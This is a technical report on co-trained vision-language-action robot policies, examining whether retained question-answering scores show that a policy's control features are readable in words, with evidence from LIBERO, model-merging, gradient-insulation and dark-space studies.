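# Question-answering scores and readable internals in co-trained robot policies

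## Robot policies built from vision-language models, and the inference in question

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy built from a vision-language model, a neural network that takes in images and text and answers in text. The VLA takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot. Many VLAs continue to train on images and text from the web alongside recordings of robots, so they can still answer questions about pictures. For example, when someone shows such a policy two cups and asks which one is dirty, it outputs "the left one", and when told to pick up the dirty cup, it moves the arm left.

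If the network can still identify the dirty cup in words, the features behind that answer may also steer the arm, and a person may be able to read those features as words and follow what the robot is doing. Whether this inference holds depends a good deal on how the VLA is built.

### From vision-language model to robot policy

The first VLA was RT-2. Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) built it by further training two existing vision-language models, PaLI-X and PaLM-E, on demonstrations from 13 robots in an office kitchen, with a short instruction attached to each demonstration. The pretrained model inside a VLA is called its backbone, and in RT-2 the backbone is the whole policy because the team added no new parameters.

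The RT-2 team encoded robot movements as text so that a network that outputs words could control an arm. One step of the arm consists of a shift along three axes, a rotation about three axes, a gripper opening and a flag that ends the episode. RT-2 divides the range of each continuous quantity into 256 equal bins, so a step becomes eight integers. The backbone predicts the tokens for these integers, called action tokens, as it would predict text. The prompt is also phrased as a question about what action the robot should take to carry out the task. PaLI-X already had a token for every integer up to 1,000, but PaLM-E did not, so the team overwrote its 256 least used tokens. During control, the software lets the network choose only among action tokens, so it cannot output a word such as "dirty" while the arm is moving. *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* (Stulp,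 Bustamante and colleagues, 2026) describes this training as relearning what the tokens mean. Symbols that stood for pieces of English come to stand for motion, so a token that prints as English may encode a movement.

At eight tokens per step, a robot that takes many steps per second needs a lot of tokens. A newer encoding, FAST, compresses a chunk of future movements by applying a discrete cosine transform to each dimension, rounding the results and merging common combinations into single tokens. Each FAST token therefore represents part of a compressed pattern and usually has no simple meaning such as "move left".

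The other way to produce movements is to add a part that doesn't output tokens. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) uses PaliGemma, an open vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, as its backbone and adds an action expert, a second set of weights with about 300 million. The two sets of weights interact only in the attention step of each layer. In attention, every position in the input (an image patch, a word or a slot for a future movement) computes a query, a key and a value. It compares its query with the keys at other positions and takes in a mixture of their values, weighted by how well the keys match. The action expert's positions attend to the backbone's positions in this way at every layer, but the image and instruction positions cannot attend to the movement positions.

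The expert learns by flow matching. In training, the team mixes a real chunk of 50 future actions, A, with random noise, ε, to get τA + (1 − τ)ε, where τ runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (the real actions). The expert learns to predict the direction that leads from the noise towards the actions. When the robot runs, the expert starts from pure noise and takes ten steps, each time adding a tenth of the predicted direction v to its current guess:

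A(τ + 0.1) = A(τ) + 0.1 · v

The backbone processes the images and instruction once, and its keys and values stay in memory for all ten steps. A final linear map turns the expert's states into directions in the space of robot actions. The policy generates no word or action tokens during this process.

A policy can combine the two designs. In *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025) train the backbone to predict FAST tokens while an action expert learns continuous movements from the backbone's keys and values. They stop the expert's training signal from changing the backbone, a technique they call knowledge insulation and this report calls gradient insulation. The action tokens are used only to train the backbone, and the expert moves the robot. In *Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kadam and Parsa (2026) call flow-matching experts the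 current default in frontier systems. They also note that Google's general-purpose Gemini 4 models work differently, controlling robot arms by writing and running code. That code is text a person can read, whereas a VLA outputs a list of numbers, and any reasons for them are inside the network.

Co-training means training on web image-text data and robot data together. RT-2's web data included visual question answering, captioning and passages that mix images with text. The aim is to keep the backbone's general knowledge while it learns to act. The benefits seem fairly specific. Driess and colleagues found co-training particularly important when a robot had to move objects that were not in its training data. In tests of π0.5, a successor to π0, web data again helped mainly with unfamiliar objects. Kadam and Parsa point out that its effect on overall task success was not statistically significant.

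A visual question answering (VQA) benchmark is a fixed set of images, questions and reference answers, and a model's VQA score is its accuracy on the questions. Developers can run the benchmark before and after robot training, without moving the robot, to see how much of the model's question-answering ability remains.

### Hidden states and the step into words

These networks are transformers, which process their input in layers. After each layer, each position holds a vector called the hidden state, 2,048 numbers long in π0's backbone. Each layer takes the incoming vector as input and adds its result to it instead of replacing it, so researchers call this running total the residual stream. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the process as the gradual refinement of a representation. To produce text, the model normalises the last hidden state and multiplies it by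 the unembedding, a matrix that turns the vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary.

A hidden state can encode many things at once. A subspace is a set of directions within it, usually far fewer than the whole. Which cup is dirty might be encoded along one direction, and how far the gripper still has to travel along a few others. The unembedding responds more strongly to some directions than to others. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) builds on work by Cancedda (2024), who used a singular value decomposition to rank directions by how strongly they affect the word scores. Cancedda called the directions with the smallest 5% of singular values the "dark space". A change along these directions barely alters any word's score, but later layers have their own weights and can still use the information there.

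### The inference in four steps

Written out, the tempting argument goes like this:

1. After robot training, the policy's VQA score is about as high as before.
2. So the language features behind its answers have survived.
3. So the same features drive its actions.
4. So a person can read the control computation in words.

Only the first line of the inference is a measurement. In the example of the robot with the cups, the measurement is that the policy still answers "the left one" when asked which cup is dirty.

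The inference from features that survive to features that drive action has some support. RT-2 could place objects next to particular numbers or icons that had never served as cues in its robot data, and it could pick a rock as an improvised hammer when the team added written reasoning. Knowledge from the web must have influenced the robot's actions in these cases, and reusing the features that already carry that knowledge would be an efficient way to do it. Driess and colleagues propose a related hypothesis, that a VLA which keeps more of its pretrained knowledge should follow instructions better, and their robots did so when gradient insulation or co-training protected the backbone. This hypothesis concerns behaviour and doesn't address whether anyone can read the features. The same team also calls language following in its improved model "still far from perfect" and suspects that correlations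 in the training data are to blame.

Training also does not require the two tasks to share features, though sharing may be likely. The objective that Driess and colleagues use adds the error on predicted tokens to the error on predicted movements, so a network that gets both right has the same loss whether it uses the same features for both or different ones. The VQA score cannot show which it uses.

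### LIBERO, and scenes that give the task away

Before asking which features carry an instruction to the arm, it makes sense to check that the instruction makes a difference at all. Most VLA papers report results on LIBERO, a simulation benchmark on which this is easy to get wrong. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, built 130 tasks for a simulated arm, with 50 human demonstrations each, and grouped them into suites:

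| Suite | Tasks | What varies between tasks |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 10 | Where the target bowl stands; the goal is always to put it on the plate |
| LIBERO-Object | 10 | Which object to pick up and place |
| LIBERO-Goal | 10 | The goal; the objects and their layout stay the same |
| LIBERO-100 | 100 | Many things at once; 90 short tasks (LIBERO-90) and 10 long ones (LIBERO-Long) |

In LIBERO-Goal, the opening image is compatible with ten different tasks, and only the instruction determines which one the robot should do. *LangForce* (2026), which proposes a training method to counter what it calls the vision shortcut, singles out this suite for the same reason. In LIBERO-Object, each target comes with its own set of surrounding objects, so a policy can learn to recognise the scene and perform the matching movement. If the demonstrators always fetched the dirty cup when a blue tray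 was on the table, for example, the robot could succeed every time by relying on the tray and ignoring the word "dirty".

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) tested this with OpenVLA-OFT, a fine-tuned version of OpenVLA, an open VLA. The experimenters kept the starting scene fixed, gave the robot the instruction for a different task that was possible in that scene, and checked which task it completed. On LIBERO-Goal, it completed the newly instructed task in 97% of episodes. On LIBERO-Object, it did so in 0 to 1%, and completed the scene's usual task in 97 to 100%. When the experimenters replaced the instruction with gibberish, success stayed at 97 to 100% on LIBERO-Object, was 61 to 64% on LIBERO-Spatial, and dropped to 10 to 13% on LIBERO-Goal.

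Policies do not always ignore a redundant instruction completely. π0.5 matched OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Goal, but on LIBERO-Object it completed the swapped-in task in 28% of episodes, the scene's usual task in 30% and neither in the remaining 42%. A policy also does not always learn a shortcut that is present in its training data. The experimenters deliberately added one by painting a coloured square, keyed to the task, into every training image of a LIBERO-Goal policy. The policy still followed swapped instructions 92% of the time, against 93% for a control without squares. They attribute this to the pretrained route from instruction to action, which already fitted the data and so made the new cue unnecessary.

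An average across the suites hides all of this. Scores are now close to the maximum, yet Kadam and Parsa cite tests in which OpenVLA and π0, both above 90% on the standard benchmark, fell to 0% when objects were moved slightly from their training positions. LIBERO-Goal is the better test of language use, but it has ten fixed goals, so an instruction could work as little more than a label that selects one of ten routines. Liu and colleagues found, with the much smaller policies they trained in 2023, that rich embeddings of the task descriptions did no better than embeddings of bare task numbers. Success on LIBERO-Goal shows that the instruction affects the action, but not that the policy uses anything like the concept of a dirty cup to choose that action.

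### Three senses of "readable"

People who call a network's internals readable can mean quite different things, and the inference slides between them.

A feature is *vocabulary-readable* if it yields meaningful words when projected through the unembedding. The usual method, the logit lens, applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding to a hidden state from an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between. If "dirty" and "left" are the highest-scoring tokens while the robot is reaching, the feature is readable in the sense that the inference requires. Researchers can treat weights the same way, and *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) labels components of a navigation policy with their highest-scoring vocabulary tokens. The logit lens misses whatever lies in the dark space, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*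 (2024) notes that it fails to give plausible predictions in some models. It also can't be applied directly to π0's action expert, because the expert's hidden states have 1,024 dimensions and the backbone's unembedding takes vectors of 2,048. The projection would first need a learned translation between the two.

Information is *probe-readable* if a simple classifier trained on hidden states can recover it. A researcher would record hidden states from many scenes, label each by the position of the dirty cup, train the classifier on some and test it on the rest. Success shows that the information is present, but the policy may not use it. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* reviews an example from audio language models. When a speaker's voice contradicts the words (a young adult says "I am an elderly adult"), probes can recover information about the voice from inside the model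 even though the model's answer matches the words.

A feature is *causally used* if changing it, with all else held fixed, changes the robot's action. The standard way to test this is activation patching, which *MicroLens* (2026) describes as replacing one internal value with its counterpart from another prompt and measuring the effect. For the cups, a researcher would run the policy once with the dirty cup on the left and once with it on the right, copy a feature from one run into the other, and see whether the arm changes course. Researchers have begun to use patching on VLAs. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) applies it to the action expert of π0.5 and the action decoder of GR00T N1.7, an open robot model from NVIDIA. Patching a whole hidden state shows only that something in it matters, so to show that the policy uses the feature for "dirty", the researcher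 has to change that feature alone.

A person can read the control computation in words only if the same feature is both readable as vocabulary words and causally used. Finding a readable feature in one place and a causally used feature in another does not show this.

### Four policies with the same score

Suppose a policy correctly answers that the left cup is dirty, and then picks it up. At least four arrangements inside the network would produce this behavior.

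The inference is correct if the policy has *shared and readable features*, meaning that the same direction that the unembedding maps to "dirty" also guides the gripper. A researcher who edits that direction then changes both the answer and the robot's reach.

Alternatively, the policy may have *separate control features that other tools can read*. The pathway that controls the arm might encode the target as an offset from the gripper, in directions that the unembedding doesn't map to meaningful tokens. A probe could still recover the offset, and patching it would redirect the arm. An overseer could use the probe to monitor such a robot quite well, but the VQA score would not have indicated that this was possible.

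The policy may instead have *separate control features that current tools can't identify*. Patching entire hidden states would then change the robot's movement, proving that something in them matters, but every attempt to identify it would fail. This failure would be partly due to the tools, so a better method could change the conclusion for the same robot.

Finally, the network may have *language features present but unused in control*. The arm would go left because the cup to pick up was nearly always on the left in the demonstrations. Editing the feature for "dirty" would change the spoken answer but not the reach. If the cups were switched, the robot would correctly report that the right one is dirty while picking up the clean one. OpenVLA-OFT's behaviour on LIBERO-Object fits such a policy, although swapping instructions cannot show whether the language features were still present.

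One network can also combine these arrangements. A policy might use its language features to choose a cup and different features to close the gripper, or it might rely on the instruction when the scene is ambiguous and on the layout when it is familiar.

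## What a retained question-answering score measures

All four arrangements can produce the same VQA score, because evaluators obtain that score without making the robot move.

### From a picture to a percentage

An evaluator gives the policy an image, usually a photograph, chart or diagram from the web, and a written question. The backbone writes an answer one token at a time, and a script checks whether it matches the reference answer. If the reference answer for the picture of the cups is "left", a strict script rejects "the one by the sink" even if that is also correct.

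A policy built like π0 does not use its action expert during this test, so deleting the expert would not change the VQA score. A policy built like RT-2 has no separate action expert, but the test scores only its text answers, so the score would be the same even if every action token it produced during control were wrong.

A VQA score reflects only information that reaches the next word, even though the test and the robot share the backbone's weights. The same layers process the cups whether the prompt asks which one is dirty or tells the robot to pick it up. But if the backbone encodes the distance from the gripper to the cup in the dark space, which barely affects the words, losing that information would ruin the robot's reach without changing the VQA score.

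### Co-training optimises the answer itself

On each web example, co-training trains the backbone to predict the next token of the reference answer, which is close to what a benchmark later scores. The training and benchmark questions can even come from the same dataset. When Hancock, Li and colleagues (2026) re-implemented π0.5 in *Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?*, half of each training batch was web data, and 35% of that web data came from VQAv2, which other teams use as a benchmark. A co-trained policy that answers well has learned what its developers trained it to do, and that part of the loss doesn't depend on how the robot moves.

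*Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot policy trained in two steps. The team first trained Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model with 4 billion parameters, on one image-text sample for every six robot samples. In this step the model, which serves as the policy's backbone, learned to predict movements through extra output positions that the team later dropped. They then froze the backbone and trained an action expert from scratch. Their VQA scores come from the backbone after both steps, but they would have been identical without the expert because the backbone was frozen during the second step.

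To get a robot to fold towels and take apart Lego, the team further trained the policy on that robot's data alone. For the simpler of their two versions, they describe unfreezing the backbone in this stage. The published VQA scores are from before this last stage and the success rates are from after it, so it is unknown how well the towel-folding robot can still answer questions.

### How much of the score survives

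In *TwinBrainVLA*, Yu, Lian and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-VL on robot data alone, with no web data, and its score on the POPE benchmark fell from 88.87% to 0.04%. POPE asks yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture, so a model that could no longer recognise anything would still score about 50% if it kept answering yes or no. At 0.04%, the model had almost stopped giving answers in that form, so we can't tell from the score how much it still recognised.

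Such a model may keep more than its score suggests. Häon and colleagues, for example, found word-like features in a policy that outputs only actions. Robot skills can also persist after scores on them fall. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports that when VLAs learned new tasks and seemed to forget old ones, a few steps of fine-tuning brought the old skills back.

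Cai and colleagues compared several policies on ten benchmarks. Of the five shown here, MMMU consists of expert-level questions from many academic subjects, AI2D covers scientific diagrams, ChartQA covers charts, and ERQA tests reasoning about physical scenes. MolmoAct is another open VLA co-trained on web data.

| Model | Image-text data in robot training | POPE | ERQA | MMMU | AI2D | ChartQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
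| π0 | No | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| π0.5 | Yes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 19.9 | 14.4 | 0.5 |
| MolmoAct | Yes | 86.6 | 33.5 | 38.0 | 72.0 | 57.1 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0, without image-text data | No | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | Yes | 88.5 | 40.8 | 46.2 | 78.7 | 59.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, its starting point | – | 89.7 | 40.0 | 51.7 | 81.6 | 76.8 |

Xiaomi's policy kept most of its question-answering ability, but how much it kept varied by benchmark. It lost about one point on POPE and nearly 18 on ChartQA. On ERQA it scored slightly higher than the model it started from. The team tentatively attribute this gain to the questions they had generated from robot recordings. ERQA has only 400 questions, so the gain is about three more correct answers.

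π0's zeros belong to a policy that works. In the same paper, π0 succeeds in 94.2% of LIBERO episodes on average, and in 95.8% on LIBERO-Goal, where only the instruction determines the task. So π0 can lose nearly all its ability to answer in words while its movements still depend on the words it receives. With ten fixed goals this doesn't require much understanding, but it does mean that a low VQA score is poor evidence that language has stopped influencing the arm.

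Scores for the same policy can also differ widely between teams. *Actions as Language* (Hancock, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports 2.0 for MolmoAct on AI2D, while Xiaomi's team reports 72.0. AI2D is multiple choice, so 2.0 is again far below chance. The most likely explanation is that the two teams prompted the model or matched its answers differently. On this benchmark, the choice of evaluation script seems to affect the score more than any change robot training made to the model's features.

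Results for co-training are mixed too. Yu and colleagues mixed general question answering and robot data in equal parts, and scores on all four of their benchmarks still fell steeply. Xiaomi's team used a much smaller share of image-text data and kept most of the scores, so the proportion alone doesn't explain the difference. The amount of data might, since Xiaomi's corpus had more than 80 million image-text samples. *A Glimpse of Training VLMs as Foundation Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) tracks a policy throughout co-training. The policy's scores dropped early, fluctuated and then partly recovered. Overall, they fell from 58.6% to 53.1% on MMMU and from 82.2% to 81.6% on CV-Bench-2D, a test of spatial perception.

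*Actions as Language* argues that co-training doesn't fix the underlying problem, which is that web text and robot data are very different. The developer also has to choose a ratio between them, and finding a good one means training a model with billions of parameters many times and testing each version on a real robot. Hancock and colleagues cite π0.5, which scored 24.0 on MMMU and 5.1 on ChartQA in their tests despite its co-training.

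Whether retaining question-answering scores also helps control seems to depend on the training recipe. *StarVLA* (2026) reports that plain co-training recovered some multimodal ability, though unstably, and raised manipulation success by 4.1% and 6.4% on two sets of simulated tasks. *InternVLA-M1* (2025) reports further gains in both multimodal ability and manipulation from training guided by spatial tasks. But *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (2026) found that a policy trained with web VQA data and gradient insulation did worse than one trained by ordinary imitation learning on two altered versions of LIBERO. Where scores and control improve together, co-training may have improved each separately, so the shared improvement isn't evidence of shared features.

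### Equal answers and unequal control

A better test checks whether policies that answer questions equally well also act equally well. *Actions as Language* contains a comparison close to this. Its policy, VLM2VLA, writes movements as ordinary text. The backbone, Gemma-3 with 12 billion parameters, names a subtask, writes a rough plan such as "move down and slightly forward", and then writes the movement as numbers. Because this resembles text the model already produces, the team could train it with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The policy kept over 85% of the base model's VQA performance.

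The team also trained a second version the same way on the same data, but replaced the digits 0 to 9 in the movements with the ten tokens that Gemma was least likely to use. Both versions kept broadly similar VQA scores, with 42.7 (digits) and 45.9 (rare tokens) on MMMU and 74.0 and 74.1 on AI2D, although the rare-token version scored much lower on ChartQA (41.8 against 58.3).

Hancock and colleagues then told a real robot to pick up the item above Ash Ketchum, a cartoon character who did not appear in the robot data. The policy with digits succeeded in 18 of 30 trials (60%) and the one with rare tokens in 9 of 30 (30%). With so few trials, the exact size of the gap is uncertain. The policy with rare tokens was competitive on simple, familiar tasks. It seems to have kept its general knowledge but used it less when moving, and the inference depends on this not happening. The researchers suspect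 a disconnect between the model's knowledge and the tokens it uses for actions.

*Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?* reports a larger experiment led by the same first author a year later, this time on gradient insulation. Driess and colleagues had always combined insulation with training on action tokens, so the backbone still learned about movement. The new experiment varies the two separately. In coupled training, the alternative to insulated training, the action expert's gradients also change the backbone. The team trained coupled and insulated models with and without action tokens, and kept question answering and other language training in all four conditions.

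Their main policy drives a car. It first writes a short rationale, naming the road users that matter and how the car should respond. The action expert then plans the car's acceleration and steering while attending to the backbone's keys and values, including those from the rationale. In 1,434 scenes, the team used a trained classifier to compare each rationale with a reference and measured the share that passed. They also had each policy drive five times in each of 827 simulated scenes and measured its progress along the route. They trained two more families of policy for robot arms, MolmoAct2 (the successor to MolmoAct) and a re-implementation of π0.5. These attempted three simulated tasks (stacking blocks, putting food in a bowl and cleaning a pan) 50 times each, with credit for partial completion.

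| Training condition | Rationales that passed | Route progress | Task progress, π0.5 version | Task progress, MolmoAct2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulated, with action tokens | 64.7% | 0.600 | 19.5% | 22.0% |
| Coupled, with action tokens | 64.9% | 0.703 | 30.7% | 24.3% |
| Insulated, without action tokens | 56.6% | 0.425 | 10.3% | 14.5% |
| Coupled, without action tokens | 63.5% | 0.601 | 32.9% | 36.5% |

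With action tokens, the insulated and coupled policies wrote equally good rationales, but the coupled one got about 17% further along its routes. Their training differed only in whether the expert's signal reached the backbone. That signal seems to have changed the backbone in a way that helped it drive without affecting the quality of its text. This is a fairly demanding case for the inference, because the policy writes its reasons just before it acts and the expert can attend to them.

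Text and driving were somewhat related, since the policy with the worst rationales also drove worst. The driving gap between the insulated and coupled policies also depended on the order of training. When the team trained the backbone alone for the first 100,000 steps, with action tokens, the two policies made almost the same progress (0.648 and 0.646). Under the same schedule without action tokens, the insulated policy produced slightly better rationales than the coupled one (63.0% against 61.3% passed) but made less progress (0.555 against 0.587).

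Hancock and colleagues had the resources for only one training run per condition, so they can't tell how much of the difference between 0.600 and 0.703 would disappear with another random seed. Coupling also helped both families of robot arm policy, with and without action tokens, which makes chance a less likely explanation. They also caution that the quality of driving rationales does not establish that a model has kept its wider abilities. A rationale is also an output, and a probe might reveal changes in the backbone that the text doesn't.

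### Adding the words back afterwards

The score can also change a great deal while control stays about the same. Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues (2026), in *Bring Back Language to Actions*, restored question answering to finished policies by merging each one with the vision-language model it came from. For every weight matrix the two have in common, they subtracted the original weights from the policy's weights to get the change that robot training had made. They split this change into components with a singular value decomposition and gave each component its own coefficient α between 0 and 1:

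W(merged) = W(original) + Σ αₖ σₖ uₖ vₖᵀ

Each term σₖuₖvₖᵀ is one component of the change. Setting every α to 0 gives the original vision-language model, and setting every α to 1 gives the policy. The team trained only the α coefficients, about 380,000 for a model with 3 billion parameters. The objective rewarded good captions and accurate actions, and penalised departures from the original model's text and from the policy's actions. The team carried the action expert over unchanged.

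π0.5's accuracy on VQAv2 rose from 8.2% to 48.7%, not far below the original model's 53.8%. Its success rate went from 88.0% to 89.3% on LIBERO-Spatial, from 90.0% to 88.1% on LIBERO-Goal and from 96.0% to 93.3% on LIBERO-Object. The method worked less well on π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs FAST tokens and has no action expert. Its VQAv2 accuracy rose from 9.9% to 28.9%, and its success rate fell by about nine points on each LIBERO suite. Aissi and colleagues think this is because π0-FAST produces words and actions through the same output, which makes the two harder to separate.

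The team also removed parts of the objective one at a time. Without the penalty for departing from the original model's text, the merged π0.5 wrote very poor captions, scoring 7.9 for overlap with reference captions, compared with 29.5 for the full method. Its success rate on robot tasks was 94.1%, compared with 93.3% for the full method. For this policy, text quality can vary almost independently of control quality.

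The merged π0.5's question-answering score of 48.7% doesn't establish that a person could read its control computation in words. The original π0.5 scored 8.2% and moved the same arm about equally well. If the merge left the control computation unchanged, that computation was just as readable when the score was 8.2%. If it wasn't readable then, the merge would have had to make it readable, and nothing in the objective is designed to do that.

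The merge changes backbone weights that the action expert depends on, so the policy's computation may have changed somewhat. The team matched the policy's actions but didn't check its internal features. The experiment also can't show that π0.5 had kept its language features in a dormant form, because the merge brings back weights from the original model.

The team also limited how many components of the change they kept in each matrix. With 16 components, captions were already about as good as they would get, but LIBERO success was still 0%. It reached 64% with 256 components and passed 90% only with 1,024. Aissi and colleagues conclude that language depends on a few directions and action on many. The language result follows partly from the method, since every component they drop reverts to the original model, which writes good captions. The action result is more informative because it shows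 that learning to control the arm changed the backbone in many small ways, most of which the policy needs.

### Whether better answers predict better control

*VLM4VLA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether vision-language models that answer questions better also make better robot policies. It turned nine open models into policies by the same method. Each policy adds one input token to its backbone and uses a small network to decode the backbone's final state at that position into movements. All the parameters were fine-tuned on robot data. The additions made up less than 1% of the parameters, so differences between the policies should come mostly from the backbones.

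Models with higher VQA scores made better policies on Calvin, a simulated set of tabletop tasks, but VQA scores had no apparent correlation with policy performance on SimplerEnv or LIBERO-Long. KosMos-2, the smallest model at 1.7 billion parameters, came last on Calvin, first on SimplerEnv, and within a point of the best on LIBERO-Long. Pretraining itself mattered, because policies that started from random weights collapsed on Calvin and SimplerEnv.

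These scores were measured before robot training, so the study doesn't directly test what a retained score predicts. The correlation also rests on only nine models, and for three of them the team had to approximate general ability from other tasks. The content of the tests may matter too, since answering a question about a chart has little to do with lifting an eggplant. Act2Answer, a benchmark, avoids that mismatch by testing a policy on the same question in words and through action.

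However, training on more relevant questions did not help. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL on question sets about robot scenes, distances and pointing before turning it into a policy. They also tried versions that other teams had prepared. Training on one set, built from real robot recordings, improved the model's score on that set's test questions by 60%. On Calvin, none of the resulting policies beat the one built from the unmodified model, and most were slightly worse.

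The team traced much of the problem to the vision encoder, the part of the backbone that turns images into vectors. When they froze it during robot training, PaliGemma, the backbone of π0, went from completing 3.5 tasks in a row on Calvin to 0.5, while freezing the word embeddings made almost no difference. To check whether the only cause was that simulated images look unlike web photographs, the team ran a further test with real images. They trained Qwen3-VL to predict FAST tokens from real robot recordings, then froze its vision encoder and turned the model into a policy. The policy succeeded in 45.7% of SimplerEnv trials if the encoder had been free to change during the FAST training, but in only 28.0% if it had stayed fixed, about the same as with no FAST training at all (27.6%). Real images alone were therefore not enough, and the encoder had to learn visual features for control that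 it had not learned from its training on images and text.

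## How a network can answer in language and act through other features

If a backbone learns new visual features for control and still answers questions as well as before, it must hold both the new features and the ones it uses to answer questions. A small example shows how this is possible.

### Two readouts from four numbers

Suppose a policy's hidden state is four numbers, h = (3, 1, −2, 4), and its vocabulary is two words. The first two numbers are the scores for "left" and "right". The third sets how many centimetres the arm moves to the right (a negative number means left), and the fourth sets how many centimetres it moves forward.

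When someone asks which cup is dirty, the policy answers "left" because that word scores 3 and the other scores 1. The arm moves 2 cm left and 4 cm forward. If a researcher changes the third number from −2 to 2, the word scores don't change, so the policy still answers "left", but the arm moves 2 cm right, towards the clean cup.

A trained network is unlikely to keep its readouts this neatly apart. Suppose instead that they overlap:

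score for "left" = h₁ − 0.2h₃

score for "right" = h₂ + 0.2h₃

movement to the right = h₃ − 0.1h₁ + 0.1h₂

The same change to the third number now affects both outputs:

| Readouts | Third number | Score for "left" | Score for "right" | Answer | Sideways movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | −2 | 3.0 | 1.0 | left | 2.0 cm left |
| Separate | 2 | 3.0 | 1.0 | left | 2.0 cm right |
| Overlapping | −2 | 3.4 | 0.6 | left | 2.2 cm left |
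| Overlapping | 2 | 2.6 | 1.4 | left | 1.8 cm right |

With overlapping readouts, the change cuts the lead of "left" by 1.6, from 2.8 to 1.2, so "left" still wins. The two words would tie if the third number rose to 5. After a softmax, the probability of "left" falls from 94% to 77%. A VQA benchmark marks the answer correct in both cases, but comparing the probabilities would reveal the change.

Something like this seems to happen in real training. *AEGIS* (Singh, 2026) fine-tuned PaliGemma 2 on LIBERO for 1,500 steps with no web data. The model's loss on 100 held-out questions, which depends on the probability it gives the right answer, rose from 0.39 to 0.78. Its accuracy on OK-VQA, a different benchmark, fell only from 60.2% to 57.4%. The comparison is rough because the two tests use different questions, but accuracy changed much less than the probabilities did.

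Overlap also complicates experiments that edit a language feature. If a researcher swaps the first two numbers in the overlapping version, the policy answers "right", and the arm moves 1.8 cm left instead of 2.2 cm. The language feature changes the movement by 4 mm, but the robot still reaches for the left cup. An experiment has to measure how much the movement changes, because a small change is likely even when other features determine where the arm goes.

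### Weak directions in a real vocabulary

When the hidden state has four numbers and the vocabulary has only two words, some changes to the hidden state must leave every word's score unchanged. In real models, the vocabulary is far larger than the hidden state. *FineART* (Choghari, Kooijmans and colleagues, 2026) gives the vocabulary of PaliGemma, π0's backbone, as 257,000 tokens, and PaliGemma's hidden state has 2,048 numbers. A matrix with so many more rows than columns usually has no direction it maps exactly to zero, so almost any change to the hidden state changes some word's score a little.

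The singular value decomposition of the matrix that turns the hidden state into word scores gives a set of perpendicular directions, each with a singular value σ. Moving the hidden state a distance d along one of them changes the list of word scores by a vector of length dσ, and changes the gap between any two words by at most √2·dσ. As long as that is smaller than the top word's lead, the answer can't change. When σ is tiny, the hidden state can move a long way without changing the answer.

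Some models have hidden-state directions with almost no direct effect on the words they produce. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found about a dozen in GPT-2 Small, which has 768 numbers in its hidden state and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The singular values of the matrix that turns the hidden state into token scores drop sharply to almost zero around the 755th. How small these values get depends partly on training. Of two otherwise identical models, the one trained with dropout, which randomly zeroes parts of the network, had lower singular values, especially among the smallest ten or so.

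Control features don't need to fit into a space as small as Cancedda's dark space (*Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, 2024), which would have about 100 directions in π0's backbone. In the four-number example, the third number affected each word a fifth as much as the word's own number did, and this was already weak enough to leave the answer unchanged.

The normalisation before the unembedding is a further complication. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) writes the full step as:

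p(next token) = softmax(U · norm(h))

Here U is the unembedding, and norm divides the hidden state by a measure of its size. That size depends on every number in the state, including numbers that no word score uses. In Gemma models, the divisor is the square root of the average of the squared numbers. For h = (3, 1, −2, 4) it is 2.74, and with the separate readouts "left" gets a probability of 67%. If the fourth number rises to 12 so that the arm reaches further forward, the divisor becomes 6.28 and the probability of "left" drops to 58%. Both word scores shrink by the same factor, so their order doesn't change.

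Stolfo and colleagues found neurons that work this way in several language models. These neurons add large vectors along the weak directions, which makes the model less confident with little effect on which word it chooses. To check whether normalisation was responsible, the team set each neuron to its average value, once letting the divisor change and once holding it fixed. Normalisation accounted for about 80% of the effect in GPT-2 Small and LLaMA2 7B, but only 30 to 40% in Gemma 2B, which is from the same family as the language model inside PaliGemma. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that the same neurons lose nearly all their influence on the word scores in models without the normalisation step.

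All of this concerns the last hidden state. Earlier in the network, a direction that the unembedding barely uses may still strongly affect the words, because later layers can convert it. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* tested this by giving language models passages that contradicted known facts. On one dataset, Qwen3-8B normally preferred the passage's answer in 88% of cases. Shuffling the dark components between positions in layers 20 to 23 reduced this to 22%, while shuffling a comparable set of stronger directions reduced it only to 81%. The dark shuffle barely affected questions about cities that the model answered from memory (100% to 99%). In Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced the preference for the passage's answer by less, from 83% to 65%.

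In a robot policy, a feature in the dark space of a middle layer might help the network use the instruction to produce an answer, so its location alone doesn't show that it is a control feature.

### Separation by layer, position and input

In the four-number example, language and control use different directions of one vector. In a policy like π0, the two outputs start from different vectors. The action expert attends to keys and values at each of the backbone's 18 layers, and each layer computes them from the hidden state that enters it. The unembedding acts on the state that leaves the last layer. The residual stream may carry a lot of information from the earlier states to the final one, but a feature can also appear in layer 8, influence the expert there and disappear by layer 18.

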